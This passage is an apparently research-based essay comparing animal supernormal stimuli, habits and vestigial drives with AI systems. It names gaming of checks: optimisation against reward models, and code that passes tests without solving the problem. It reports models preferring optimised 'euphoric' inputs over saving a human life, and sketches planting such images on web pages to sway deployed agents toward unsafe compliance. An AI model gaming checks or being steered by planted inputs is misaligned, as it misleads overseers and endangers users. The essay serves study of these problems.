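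The explanation doesn't depend on anything peculiar to brains, so an artificial network that learns to tell two things apart should show the same bias. In *Artificial neural networks as models of stimulus control*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (1998) trained small networks on tasks from published animal experiments, and the networks reproduced the animals' peak shift and responses to intensity. A model built to match known results may match them because its makers tuned it to, so the follow-up is stronger evidence. In *How training and testing histories affect generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2007) showed that a network developed to explain other findings also reproduced how peak shift depends on the order and manner of training, including training in which the animal makes almost no errors. Neither paper is about large modern models, whose inputs have no single scale such as brightness.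 Better evidence about those models comes from searching for the inputs they respond to most.

### Optimising against a reward model

AI developers first ran into the problem when they trained language models on human judgements. People can't rate every answer a model writes during training, so developers use some ratings to train a *reward model*, a network that predicts how people would rate an answer. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is in the same position as the gull, because it learned from ordinary answers and the language model keeps producing new ones until one scores higher.

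Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). To avoid paying for endless human ratings, they let one large reward model stand in for the human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts and optimised answers against the small ones. The small model's score kept climbing. The large model's score climbed for a while, levelled off and then fell. When they optimised by generating many answers and keeping the one that scored best, the true score followed

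R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original model would write, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5, and by 10 all the gain has gone. Larger reward models, and ones trained on more data, held out for longer.

Some exaggeration therefore raised the true score, and only further exaggeration lowered it. An obvious fix is to train several reward models and trust an answer only if they agree. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that this reduces the problem without eliminating it, because the models share some of their mistakes. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that methods that skip the reward model and train directly on people's choices show a similar rise and fall. For mathematics and programming, developers have since made more use of programs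 that check the answer. These programs don't reward answers for being long or flattering, but a model can still exploit a gap in the check, for instance by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

The language model's behavior is a case of reward misspecification, because the model does exactly what its score rewards. Only the reward model resembles an animal facing a supernormal stimulus.

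### Images made for a network

A search can also work directly on the input. *Feature visualisation* keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the picture, the reverse of ordinary training. It starts from random noise or a photograph, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the activity of some chosen part of the network, changes all the pixels slightly to increase that activity, and repeats. Evans (2019), in *Sensory Optimization*, compares the results to the superstimuli of animal research because they are simplified inputs, unlike anything in the training data, that activate the network intensely.

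Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, applied this to a network that takes in video and predicts what a brain scanner would record at about 20,000 points on the human cortex. They optimised a still image to raise the predicted activity of the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects, while keeping predicted activity elsewhere low. After 3,000 steps, the image had recognisable eyes, nose ridges and jaw lines. Its predicted activation was 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for a portrait photograph.

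That comparison used one photograph, and the ratio depends on where the scale starts. Zero is average activity, and random noise scored −0.02. Measured from the noise score, the optimised image scored 3.6 times as high as the photograph. More importantly, nobody showed the image to a person in a scanner. The search may have found something that excites a human face area more than any real face does, or it may have found a flaw in how the network represents faces. Bladon and Bent lean towards the second explanation. They call the images adversarial super-stimuli and note that a colour version scored slightly higher partly because it added fine texture that has little to do with faces.

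### Sunlight, fresh bread and a human life

In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues investigated what 56 language models prefer. According to Williams's *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), their basic method was to place two conversations in a model's input, laid out as if the model had taken part in both, and ask which had made it happier or less sad. The model could answer only A or B.

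From many such choices they calculated a score for each experience. They assumed that an experience has an average value μ and a spread σ, and that the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns a gap of zero into 50% and larger gaps into probabilities closer to 100%. If A averages 1, B averages 0 and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose A about 92% of the time. A good fit shows that the model's choices are consistent. It doesn't show what they are about, since a model that consistently ranked cities by population would fit the formula just as well.

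The researchers then optimised inputs to win these comparisons and called the winners *euphorics*. They used reinforcement learning to find text euphorics. The one for Qwen 2.5 72B lists sunlight through leaves, children's laughter, freshly baked bread, soft grass, a loved one's hand, a cup of tea, gratitude and peace. The Center for AI Safety reports that models in contrived settings chose such a string over saving a human life. Its newsletter, *New Research on AI Wellbeing*, mentions models that preferred cosy afternoons to curing cancer.

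For images, the researchers adjusted the pixels directly, as in feature visualisation. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), an online guide to the study, follows one search on a Qwen model that can process images. The image started at a score of about −2, overtook the best natural image after about 75 steps and settled near 4.5. The finished images look like coloured static to people, but the models described kittens, baby pandas, a woman holding a laughing baby, and a Buddha in a garden.

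In one test, a model chose repeatedly among four options that looked alike. Each led to a different pool of images: euphoric ones, good natural ones, poor natural ones, or images optimised to be disliked. The model had to try each option once and could then choose freely. According to the guide, three models learned which option led to the euphoric images and picked it 61%, 78% and 82% of the time over 100 rounds, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

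The searches used only the A-or-B choices, but other measures changed too. Models' ratings of their own happiness rose from 5.3 to 6.5 on a seven-point scale, and their writing became more cheerful, while their scores on standard ability tests hardly changed. The Center for AI Safety reasonably takes this as evidence that the measures reflect one underlying thing, but that thing need not be a state of wellbeing. A model may write more cheerfully about a picture simply because it takes the picture to show kittens and laughing babies.

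### A giant egg or adversarial noise

The text strings fit the animal comparison well. People write warmly about sunlight, bread and a loved one's hand, and the search put more of these things into a string than any normal description of an afternoon would contain. Readers can see this exaggeration without special equipment. It is the equivalent of adding stimulation for an animal, which Ghirlanda and Enquist's review suggests should produce the strongest responses.

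The images look more like *adversarial inputs*, which are calculated to push a network towards a chosen output, often through changes too small for a person to notice. Many small effects add up, as the overlap formula shows. An image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 colour values. Suppose each value has a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 in the model's score, and each changes by 0.01. Random changes mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.04, but if every change is in the favourable direction, the score moves by nearly 20. Real networks aren't this simple, but the arithmetic explains why a search can find a powerful image that photographs never come near.

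The images could still be supernormal stimuli even though they look like noise to people. The banded red rod doesn't look like a gull to people either. Ghirlanda and Enquist's point about receptors implies that the resemblance that matters is the one the animal's own senses register, and the models' reports do mention kittens. But the noise images differ from an egg or a rod in another way. Experimenters can enlarge an egg in small steps and watch the preference grow from one that is plainly about eggs. A comparable series for a euphoric image would run in small steps from a photograph of a kitten to the static. If the score rose steadily along the way, that would be better evidence that the static is an exaggerated kitten.

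The lack of transfer between models is also hard to interpret. According to the guide, an image optimised for one model has little or no effect on another, whereas adversarial images for classifiers often fool several networks. The images may exploit quirks of each model rather than anything as general as a taste for pleasant things. However, models could share such a taste and still respond to different images, because models with different training are more like two species than two gull chicks, and a plover and a pigeon would not be expected to prefer the same egg.

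Optimised images don't have to look like static. Evans shows images resembling dogs, birds and insects that the same kind of search produced from a network trained to resist adversarial changes. Whether a search produces an exaggerated but recognisable object or noise therefore depends partly on how developers trained the network.

### Who would make such inputs

Beer bottles became a trap for beetles by accident. They are large, shiny and brown, a combination so simple that people were bound to leave something like it in the bush eventually. A model could also encounter exaggerated text by accident, or someone could write it on purpose, since writing sentimental prose requires no access to the model's weights. A favourable combination of an image's 196,608 colour values won't turn up by accident, so someone has to search for it, and the study's method needs the weights to calculate each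 step.

This limits who could use the images. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but a person who controls their own copy has little need for euphorics, because they can retrain it to do what they want. An attacker would gain more if somebody else had deployed a model with public weights as an agent that looks at web pages. The attacker could then optimise an image on a private copy and plant it where the agent would see it. The effect would probably be small, because when researchers offered euphoric images as a reward for complying with unsafe requests, compliance rose by less than 10 percentage points, and mostly by less than 5. The guide suggests this could change as models do more on their own. That is a guess, but a sensible one, because an agent that chooses which pages to visit has more opportunities to return to one.

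Developers are a more likely source of these triggers than attackers. They have the weights and the computing power, and they routinely train against a reward model, which is a search for inputs that the reward model overrates. Food companies have run a similar search on the human taste for sweetness.

### Whether a stated preference is a drive

A model that answers "A" to a hypothetical question isn't seeking anything, so its answer is weak evidence of a drive. When it prefers a list of pleasant sensations to a human life, it gives up nothing, receives nothing and saves nobody. Williams argues more generally that experiments of this kind don't distinguish a good or bad state from a preference, a judgement about value or a role the model is playing. The philosopher Jeff Sebo makes a similar point in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026), that the system may be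 representing what a helpful assistant would feel. A model that was only playing the assistant well would also say that a jailbreak attempt made the assistant unhappy.

*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) found robust correlations between models' stated preferences and their behaviour, but only in certain models and more strongly in some conditions than in others. Models' ratings of their own wellbeing were generally inconsistent when the experimenters reworded the questions without changing their meaning. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues more confidently that a history of rejection lowers a model's sense of how it is doing, and that the resulting state predicts actions that matter for safety.

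The repeated-choice experiment is better evidence of a drive than any of the ratings, because the models had to find the euphoric option and went back to it. In the Center for AI Safety's other behavioural test, models that had a tool for ending conversations used it more often in the ones they scored as bad. But the models didn't have to give anything up to choose the euphoric option. A beetle that stays on a bottle while ants bite it shows how much it will put up with, and Dawkins would ask what an animal will work for. A similar test for models could make each visit to the euphoric option use up a turn that the model needs to finish a task. The offer of images in return for unsafe compliance comes closest to such a test, and the models gave up little.

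Even a strong result would not show whether the drive had outlived a purpose. The gull's preference for large eggs has a plausible history, and the reward rule for the key-collecting agents is known exactly. Nobody has traced which part of training made Qwen favour sunlight and bread. Human raters may have rewarded warm answers, or the model may have picked up the preference from the writing it first learned to imitate, in which case no reward shaped it.

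## Habits that survive the loss of their reward

A laboratory rat's habits, unlike Qwen's preference for sunlight and bread, can have a known origin because psychologists control every pellet of food the rat earns. A rat presses a lever because pressing has brought it food before, so its behaviour has much the same kind of history as a trained agent's. An experimenter can spoil the food and see whether the rat keeps pressing.

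The idea that a learned motive can outlast its origin is older than these experiments. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but stop depending on them, which he called *functional autonomy*. One of his examples is a man who first went to sea to earn a living and still craves the sea as a wealthy banker. Another is a workman who can't do a sloppy job even when careful work costs him money.

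Such examples don't rule out the possibility that a new reward has replaced the old one, since the banker may enjoy sailing. Allport's animal evidence is somewhat better. A researcher twice put collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on rats' ears, which made them scratch and clean themselves. A month after the experiment began, their ears showed no irritation under a microscope, but the rats were still making many cleaning movements. Allport also mentions rats that learned a habit while hungry and often performed it when full. Neither finding shows whether the animals took account of what their behaviour now achieved.

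### One lever and two foods

In an *outcome devaluation* test, an experimenter makes a reward worthless to an animal and then checks whether the animal still works for it. Adams and Dickinson ran the classic version in 1981, which Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011) describe in *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children*. Rats first learned to press a lever for food pellets, and they also received a second kind of food whether or not they pressed. Then, away from the lever, the experimenters made one of the two foods aversive by pairing it with illness. They then gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced any food.

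The test has to leave out the food because, if pellets arrived, the rats could learn on the spot that pressing now led to something nasty. Without pellets, a rat can adjust only by combining two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets go with illness.

The second food also controls for the effects of illness, since a rat that has recently been ill might press less simply because it feels unwell. All the rats compared had come to dislike a food, but only some had earned that food by pressing. Those rats pressed significantly less than the others. Psychologists call behaviour *goal-directed* if it declines when the animal no longer wants the reward, and a *habit* if it doesn't.

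In 1982, Adams rewarded 100 presses with food in one group of rats and 500 in another before the food lost its value. The rats with 100 rewarded presses then pressed less, but those with 500 pressed as much as rats whose food was still good. The extra training had made the rats' behaviour less sensitive to the reward's value.

Long training doesn't always make animals insensitive to a reward's value. Colwill and Rescorla found in the 1980s that rats with a choice of two actions, each producing a different food, remained sensitive even after extensive training. Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) then showed that a variety of foods alone didn't preserve this sensitivity. Rats that earned one food and got another for free became insensitive, although they had eaten as much of each food as rats that earned both.

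Klossek and colleagues tested the effect of choice on 42 children aged three and four. The children touched pictures of butterflies on a screen to play clips from two cartoons. Half always saw both butterflies and could choose, while the others saw one at a time. After about ten clips of each cartoon, the experimenters replayed clips from one cartoon until it had presumably become boring. For the next minute, touching the butterflies did nothing. The children who had been able to choose now favoured the butterfly that had played the fresher cartoon, but the others did not.

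Less than seven minutes of training was therefore enough to make children who had no choice keep responding after a cartoon became dull. This may not have been the same kind of habit as the rats', though. Having to choose may help a child learn which butterfly plays which cartoon, and a child who hasn't learned this can't adjust when one cartoon becomes dull.

### Stored values and planning

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explained these results with two methods from reinforcement learning. The *model-free* method stores a single number for each action, which summarises how much reward has tended to follow it but not what the reward was. The *model-based* method learns which action leads to which situation, and works out an action's value afresh by looking ahead.

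Suppose a rat presses a lever, which drops a pellet into a tray, and then goes to the tray to eat it. A good pellet is worth 1 and no pellet is worth 0. A planner calculates the value Q of an action a in a situation s as

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · max Q(s′, a′)

where T is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, and the maximum picks the best action available there. At the end of the chain, the value is whatever the food is worth now. If pressing always delivers a pellet, it is worth 1.

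The stored value changes only when the rat acts. Daw and colleagues use a version that also keeps track of uncertainty, but in its simplest form the rule is

new Q = old Q + α · (V − old Q)

where α sets the speed of learning. After a press, V is the stored value of the best next action, which is going to the tray. After the rat has gone to the tray, V is the worth of the pellet it finds. The table shows what happens if α is 0.5 and illness reduces the worth of a pellet from 1 to 0.

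| Stage | Planner's value of pressing | Stored value of pressing | Stored value of going to the tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After the illness, before any new press | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After earning one bad pellet | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After earning two | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After earning three | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

A rat that plans can adjust as soon as it learns that the food is now bad, without pressing the lever again. If the rat relies instead on a stored value for pressing, the first bad pellet doesn't change that value, because the rat updates it before reaching the tray. The correction moves back from the food to the press one step at a time, over repeated trials.

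To turn values into behaviour, Daw and colleagues make the probability of each action proportional to e raised to the power βQ. If β is 3 and the only alternative is to visit the empty tray, which is worth 0, both methods give a 95% chance of pressing after training. After the illness, the planner's chance of pressing falls to 50% because neither action is worth anything, while the stored value still gives 95%. No pellets arrive in the actual test, so the stored value soon falls, but it falls just as fast for rats whose food is still good, so the two groups press at the same rate.

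Daw and colleagues propose that the brain relies on either planning or stored values, whichever is less uncertain at the time. Planning takes time and memory, and they assume that each step of looking ahead adds some error. Stored values are quick to use but need more experience to become accurate. Planning is therefore more reliable early in training, when experience is scarce, and stored values are more reliable later. If there are several actions and foods to learn about, experience is spread more thinly and planning remains more reliable. It also remains more reliable for actions right next to the reward, which may be why well-trained rats still visit the tray less after devaluation even when their lever-pressing doesn't change.

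Brain lesions support the division. Rats with damage to the dopamine supply of the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, remain sensitive to devaluation however long they train. Damage to part of the prefrontal cortex makes even moderately trained rats insensitive. The theory of how the brain chooses between the methods is less secure. In the simulations, stored values take over lever-pressing because the researchers assumed some error in each step of planning, and they were trying to reproduce results they already knew.

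On this account, a habit isn't a malfunction, because both methods are ways to get the same reward, and a stored value is a good substitute for planning as long as the worth of the food rarely changes. A planner can also combine the methods by looking ahead a step or two and using stored values for the rest. In the example above, a planner that looked only as far as the tray and then used its stored value of 1 would keep pressing for spoiled food.

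### Lit keys and wooden coins

A rat loses very little by pressing a lever for nothing during a short test, but some pigeons have kept up a learned behaviour that made them miss meals.

Pigeons start to peck at a small disc on the wall, called a key, if it lights up shortly before a feeder opens, although they would get the food anyway. In 1969, D. R. Williams and H. Williams changed the arrangement so that a peck turned off the light and cancelled the food, but most of the birds kept pecking. According to Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, only one bird in the first experiment collected more than 90% of the available food.

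The birds may have been pecking to turn off the light. Whenever they didn't peck, the light went out just as the food arrived, so they might have come to find the light going out rewarding. In 1972, Schwartz tested this in *The role of positive conditioned reinforcement in the maintenance of keypecking* by keeping the light on until the feeder closed. Two pigeons could still turn off the light by pecking, and they pecked in 47% and 50% of trials. For two others, a peck cancelled the food but didn't affect the light. They pecked in 65% and 66% of trials and so lost about two-thirds of their meals.

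The birds did respond to consequences. When Williams and Williams added a second key that was harmless to peck, the birds came to favour it, and when the experimenters swapped the keys' roles without any signal, the birds switched too. They learned where to peck more easily than they learned not to peck. Schwartz and Williams (1972) offer a reason in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*. Short pecks were equally frequent whether or not reward depended on them, while long pecks responded to reward. They suggest that the short pecks come from the pigeon's normal way of feeding.

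A later paper, *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective* (2006), challenged the whole finding. Cancelling the food whenever a bird pecked "virtually eliminated" pecking in 12 pigeons, which ended up averaging 1.3 pecks a minute. One difference, that the light stayed on for a fixed time whatever the bird did, probably doesn't explain the result, because the two birds that pecked most in Schwartz's experiment had the same arrangement.

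Lesaint and colleagues suggest that the experiments disagreed because the birds differed. Their model combines a planner with a second system that attaches value to objects, such as the key. A simulated pigeon soon stops pecking if the planner has more weight, but loses almost half of its food if the second system does. The researchers set the weights by hand, so the model shows only that differences between birds could explain the disagreement.

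The model also explains why the pecking doesn't die out. Each time the bird holds back, food follows the light, which makes the light more attractive and another peck more likely. The pigeon's pecking therefore still depends on food, unlike the rat's pressing, which has survived the loss of its reward.

Keller and Marian Breland saw something similar in their business, which trained animals for shows, shop displays and television. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they report having trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. In one act, a pig carried large wooden coins to a piggy bank and received food after every four or five. Pigs learned this quickly and did it well for weeks or months, but then began to drop the coins, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, which was too slow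 to earn enough food in a day. Making the pigs hungrier made the problem worse. A raccoon that was supposed to put two coins in a box spent minutes rubbing them together instead.

Pigs root for food, and raccoons rub and wash theirs. The Brelands concluded that learned behaviour tends to drift towards a species' instinctive ways of getting food, and called this *instinctive drift*. Their evidence is a selection of stories about their own failures as trainers, mostly without figures, but the trouble with the coins appeared in pig after pig. This is the reverse of what happened to Adams's rats, because the food for carrying coins was as good as ever, yet the trained act gave way to an older one that earned nothing.

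### Do people form such habits?

Adams's result has been hard to reproduce in people, though anyone who has driven to an old address by mistake will find it believable. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty succeeded in 2009 with 31 participants, who pressed keys for two snacks and then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. Participants who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than those who had trained for one day.

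De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five experiments that failed to find such an effect. In one, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some had six training trials and the others had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students so. Students with longer training were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist. Two of the other experiments repeated the snack study.

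In 2022, Pool, Gera and colleagues reported a larger test in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression*. Four laboratories repeated the snack study with more than 300 people. The main analysis, which was registered in advance, showed no effect of longer training. In an unplanned analysis, people with little stress seemed to become more habitual with training, while people under more stress were habitual from the start. This might explain the conflicting results, but unplanned analyses often turn up patterns by chance, so it needs a separate test.

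Some of the earlier evidence for human habits is also in doubt. *Kicking the habit* (2018) re-examined a test that had seemed to reveal habits and found that people knew about the outcomes and could have used that knowledge to make their choices. Gardner (2024), in *What is habit and how can it be used*, notes that in everyday settings, too, people don't reliably show habits that persist against their goals, though such habits are common in laboratory animals.

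These failures count against a general rule that the more often an action earns reward, the less its performer cares what the reward is worth. They don't show that people have no habits, because three days of pressing keys is very little practice compared with years of driving the same route, and people who know they are in an experiment may pay closer attention than usual.

### Frozen weights

A habit that survives devaluation still usually fades if the animal keeps performing it without reward. Pigeons mostly stop pecking a lit key when food no longer follows the light. In an earlier version of the cartoon experiment, every touch played a clip, and many children stopped almost as soon as touching did nothing. Klossek and colleagues then varied the number of touches needed so that the children would persist long enough to be tested.

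A network with frozen weights, by contrast, stays in the second row of the table however many bad pellets it earns. We would therefore learn almost nothing about it from a simple devaluation test, because it would count as habitual whatever it had learned. A fair test needs an agent that can find out what things are currently worth. Researchers could display a number beside each object in a maze, vary the numbers during training, and reward the agent accordingly. They could then set the number to zero for an object that had almost always been valuable. An agent that avoided the object the first time it saw the zero would be using current worth, although none of its weights had changed.

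A network can do something like planning even after its weights are frozen. In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues trained a network with a built-in memory on a two-stage choice task, then froze its weights. Each first choice usually led to one second stage but occasionally to the other. If a rare route leads to a reward, an agent that relies on stored values repeats its first choice, whereas a planner switches to the choice that usually leads to the rewarded stage. The frozen network behaved like the planner. Ordinary reward-based training had set its weights, so a simple training method can produce behavior more complex than a habit.

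A language model can learn from text that an outcome has lost its value. If a user says a report is no longer needed, the model learns this without having to produce another report first, just as Adams and Dickinson's rats learned about the food away from the lever. The model can use this information, but it may not if training has rewarded it for finishing reports regardless.

Researchers could measure this by rewarding a model for using two tools that produce different kinds of result, then telling it that one kind has become worthless and counting how often it calls each tool before any new results come back. They would also have to check that the model understood and believed the message. De Wit and colleagues did this with their students by asking them afterwards how sure they had been that no shock would come. If a model could say which result was worthless but kept calling the tool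 that produced it, ignorance would not explain its behaviour.

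## How long a drive lasts after selection or training changes

A network with frozen weights keeps its habits. But developers often resume training with a different reward, and animals keep breeding after their predators have died out. An old drive may then fade within a few generations or last for tens of thousands of years, depending largely on whether the new conditions work against it.

*Relaxed selection in the wild* (Lahti, Johnson and colleagues, 2009) defines *relaxed selection* as the weakening or removal of a pressure that used to maintain a trait. A trait can persist after it becomes useless. If having it doesn't reduce survival or reproduction, only mutation and genetic drift can erode it. Selection no longer removes mutations that damage the trait, so they accumulate. If having the trait does reduce survival or reproduction, animals without it leave more offspring, and it disappears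 much faster.

A simplified calculation shows how much difference a cost makes. Suppose a behaviour depends on one gene, and mutation breaks one working copy in 100,000 each generation. If the behaviour is free, it takes about 69,000 generations for the expected share of working copies to fall by half. Now suppose that animals without the behaviour leave a fraction s more offspring. The odds of finding a broken copy then grow as

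odds after t generations = starting odds · (1 + s)^t

Broken copies take about 920 generations to go from 1% to 99% of the population if their selective advantage (s) is 1%, and fewer than 100 if it is 10%.

Most behaviours depend on many genes, which makes their long survival harder to explain. If a behaviour neither helped nor harmed the animal and depended on 100 genes that did nothing else, half the population would lose it in about 700 generations. A behaviour that survives much longer probably shares genes with something the animal still needs. Lahti and colleagues call this *buttressing pleiotropy*. They thought it was likely in behaviour, because many activities use the same nerves and hormones, but nobody had yet demonstrated it directly in a wild population.

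According to Lahti and colleagues, most studies that looked for selection against a useless trait found it. Some traits do harm in any environment. For example, the altered enzyme that lets some mosquitoes resist insecticide works less well in their nervous systems. In other cases the harm depends on the surroundings. Sticklebacks grow more slowly while developing armour plates in fresh water, but not in salt water.

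Many behaviours avoid both disadvantages because they occur only when triggered. A squirrel that can fight snakes but never meets one spends no energy on fighting them, so selection barely favours squirrels that lack the ability.

### Snakes that left, songs without sound

The best-studied example comes from Richard Coss's work on California ground squirrels. Around Lake Tahoe, where there are no predatory snakes, squirrels still recognise a rattlesnake and throw sand at it. Lahti and colleagues estimate that the squirrels' ancestors last faced such snakes about 70,000 years ago. Since then, the squirrels have lost nearly all their resistance to rattlesnake venom. Arctic ground squirrels, after an estimated three million years without such snakes, have no resistance and show no sign of recognising a rattlesnake.

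Resistance seems to decline gradually. Ecology Center's *The Best of Enemies* reports that squirrels whose ancestors had lived without rattlesnakes for 9,000 years were less resistant than those still living among them, and that squirrels on islands colonised about 60,000 years ago were less resistant still. The dates are estimates, and an occasional stray snake would have left no trace. But an explanation based on a few strays would have to account for why the squirrels kept the behaviour and lost the resistance.

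Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey (2022), in *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours*, extend the range for the squirrels' defences to 300,000 years. They add that squirrels with no snakes to fear are cautious around sticks that look like snakes. The table combines cases from the two reviews.

| Animal | What changed | Time since the change | What happened to the behaviour |
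|---|---|---|---|
| California ground squirrel | No predatory snakes | 70,000 to 300,000 years | Persists to some degree |
| Arctic ground squirrel | No predatory snakes | About 3 million years | Gone |
| Père David's deer | Few or no ticks in captivity | About 800 years | Grooming pattern mostly persists |
| Trinidadian guppy | Moved to a stream with few predators | 16 years, about 50 generations | Schooling unchanged |
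| Water flea | Fewer predatory fish | 10 years | No longer avoids light when it smells fish |

The guppies may not have had enough time, since another population showed weaker defences after about 100 generations. The deer are also a doubtful case, because they all descend from 18 captive animals and may have had little genetic variation for selection to act on.

The persistence of singing movements in Hawaiian field crickets is harder to explain. A parasitic fly finds males by their song, and in several populations mutations have changed the males' wings so that they make little or no sound. The silent males still make the wing movements of singing, which use energy every night and attract no mates. Rayner and colleagues report no reduction in these movements after at least 50 generations. They suggest that the nerve circuits that drive the wings also serve other behaviours, so a mutation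 that stopped the movements would do too much damage to those behaviours. Lahti and colleagues had this kind of sharing in mind.

Species that no longer reproduce sexually allow a direct comparison between harmless and harmful traits. Females that still court and mate waste energy on it. Males are born only occasionally and leave hardly any offspring whatever they do, so selection barely affects their behaviour. Male courtship has tended to last much longer than female courtship.

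A behaviour can also fade without evolution. Moose that grow up where people have wiped out the predators are less watchful, but mothers that lose calves to returning wolves quickly become watchful again. Their drive was still there but unused, and anyone surveying the moose before the wolves returned would have recorded it as lost.

### One predator can preserve the defences against another

Daniel Blumstein argued in *Moving to suburbia* (2002) that selection should remove wallabies' habit of looking up from their food on islands without predators, because a wallaby that keeps looking up eats less. In 2004, he and two colleagues reported that this had happened to tammar wallabies in New Zealand in about 130 years. Wallabies usually look around less in larger groups, but these no longer did, and they recognised predators less well.

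Tammar wallabies on Kangaroo Island, off South Australia, kept more of their defences for much longer. After about 9,500 years apart from most mammalian predators, they still became more watchful at the sight of a fox. Eagles had continued to hunt them. *Overcoming the phantoms of the past* (2023), a study of island pitvipers, describes the same pattern across kangaroos and wallabies, in which populations that lost every predator soon lost their defences, while those that lost only one or two changed little.

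*Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté* sets out Blumstein's explanation, the *multipredator hypothesis*. When several predators hunt the same animal, its defences evolve together, and inherited differences that affect one defence tend to affect the others. Eagles that catch careless wallabies therefore also maintain the wallabies' response to predators on the ground.

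Lizards on Greek islands fit the hypothesis, though *What Need for Speed?* (2025) measured their running speed rather than their behaviour. They ran slowest on islands with no predators, fastest on islands with mammals such as cats, and at speeds in between where only other predators remained. Most of these islands have been separate for 1,000 to 10,000 years. The predators were not randomly assigned, so the islands may also differ in other ways.

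If the hypothesis is right, some drives that look like relics still have a purpose. A Kangaroo Island wallaby's specific response to foxes is useless if no fox ever comes, but its broader drive to be wary still protects it from eagles.

Even a whole set of linked drives disappears faster when it puts the animal at a greater disadvantage. *Evolutionary dynamics in the Anthropocene* (2020) found that fear faded quickly in domesticated animals, and faster in herbivores than in omnivores or carnivores. This is probably because herbivores spend much of the day eating low-quality food, so they lose more by stopping to look for danger.

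### The pronghorn's missing pursuer

The American pronghorn is better known than these animals but is a weaker example. Pronghorn can run at up to 100 kilometres an hour, far faster than any predator they now face. Byers argues in *American Pronghorn* that their speed and their habit of gathering in groups are defences against hyenas, lions and cheetah-like cats that died out about 10,000 years ago. Rayner and colleagues call this argument controversial.

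Later research has made the cat seem less like a cheetah. *Elbow-joint morphology in the North American ‘cheetah-like’ cat Miracinonyx trumani* cites studies suggesting that it was a generalist that could still grapple with its prey, whereas specialised runners have limbs that make grappling difficult. UC Santa Cruz's *Not a cheetah* (2026) uses ancient DNA to identify the puma as its closest living relative, and reports that cats in the Yukon probably ate fish. But ancestry doesn't show how fast an animal could run, and the Yukon is only part of the cat's range. In Wyoming it hunted pronghorn, bighorn sheep and horses, according to Des Moines University's *DMU Researcher Publishes Two Studies On the Extinct American Cheetah-Like Cat* (2026).

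Older fossils suggest that pronghorn speed evolved before the American cheetah. Scott's *Fossils Show Pronghorn Speed Predates the American Cheetah by 5 Million Years* describes ankle bones of early pronghorn relatives from 12.5 to 8 million years ago that already had the proportions of a modern pronghorn's. Those proportions may have helped the animals travel between patches of habitat as forests broke up. The American cheetah appeared only about 2.5 million years ago, according to Nautilus' *How the Fastest Land Animal in North America Got Its Need for Speed* (2026).

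The bones show that the build for running is old, but not that these beagle-sized animals could reach 100 kilometres an hour. Predators could have made an already good runner faster. However, if efficient running still helps pronghorn cover long distances, their speed may still be partly useful. No pronghorn population kept its fast predators, so nobody can make the comparison that Coss made with squirrels.

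### One goal, then another

Brown and Young's maze experiments provide that kind of comparison for trained agents. They first trained 12 agents, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. They made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another three million steps on a different red or black object. This produced 96 two-stage agents, for a total of 108 agents.

Brown and Young then tested every agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, which came in four colours and six shapes, running 100 two-object mazes for each pair. In some runs, the agent reached neither object. The agents' preference scores predicted their choices in these mazes 89.73% of the time, excluding near-ties and averaging over about 298 agents. Some of those agents had also trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

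Agents trained on a new goal kept preferences from the old one. An agent that learned to fetch a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and it also valued crosses. Across the agents trained in two stages, a feature that belonged only to the first goal scored much higher than in otherwise similar agents whose first goal lacked it.

The result was different when the two goals shared a feature. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent preferred red more strongly than before, but it preferred crosses much less strongly than did an agent trained only on the red cross. Its existing preference for red had largely blocked a preference for crosses from forming. Reversing the order of the goals could therefore change an agent's final preferences, but only if the goals had a feature in common.

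Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so either of these two agents could be a fluke. The averages across dozens of agents are more reliable.

### Ten numbers in place of 4.8 million

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, imitates training on ten hidden, or latent, numbers instead of the network's 4.8 million weights. These numbers determine a value for each of the four colours and six shapes, and an object's value v is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. The probability that the agent reaches the object, rather than running out of time, is

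p = e^v / (1 + e^v)

At each stage of training, the method adjusts the numbers in small steps to increase

J = p + τ · h(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

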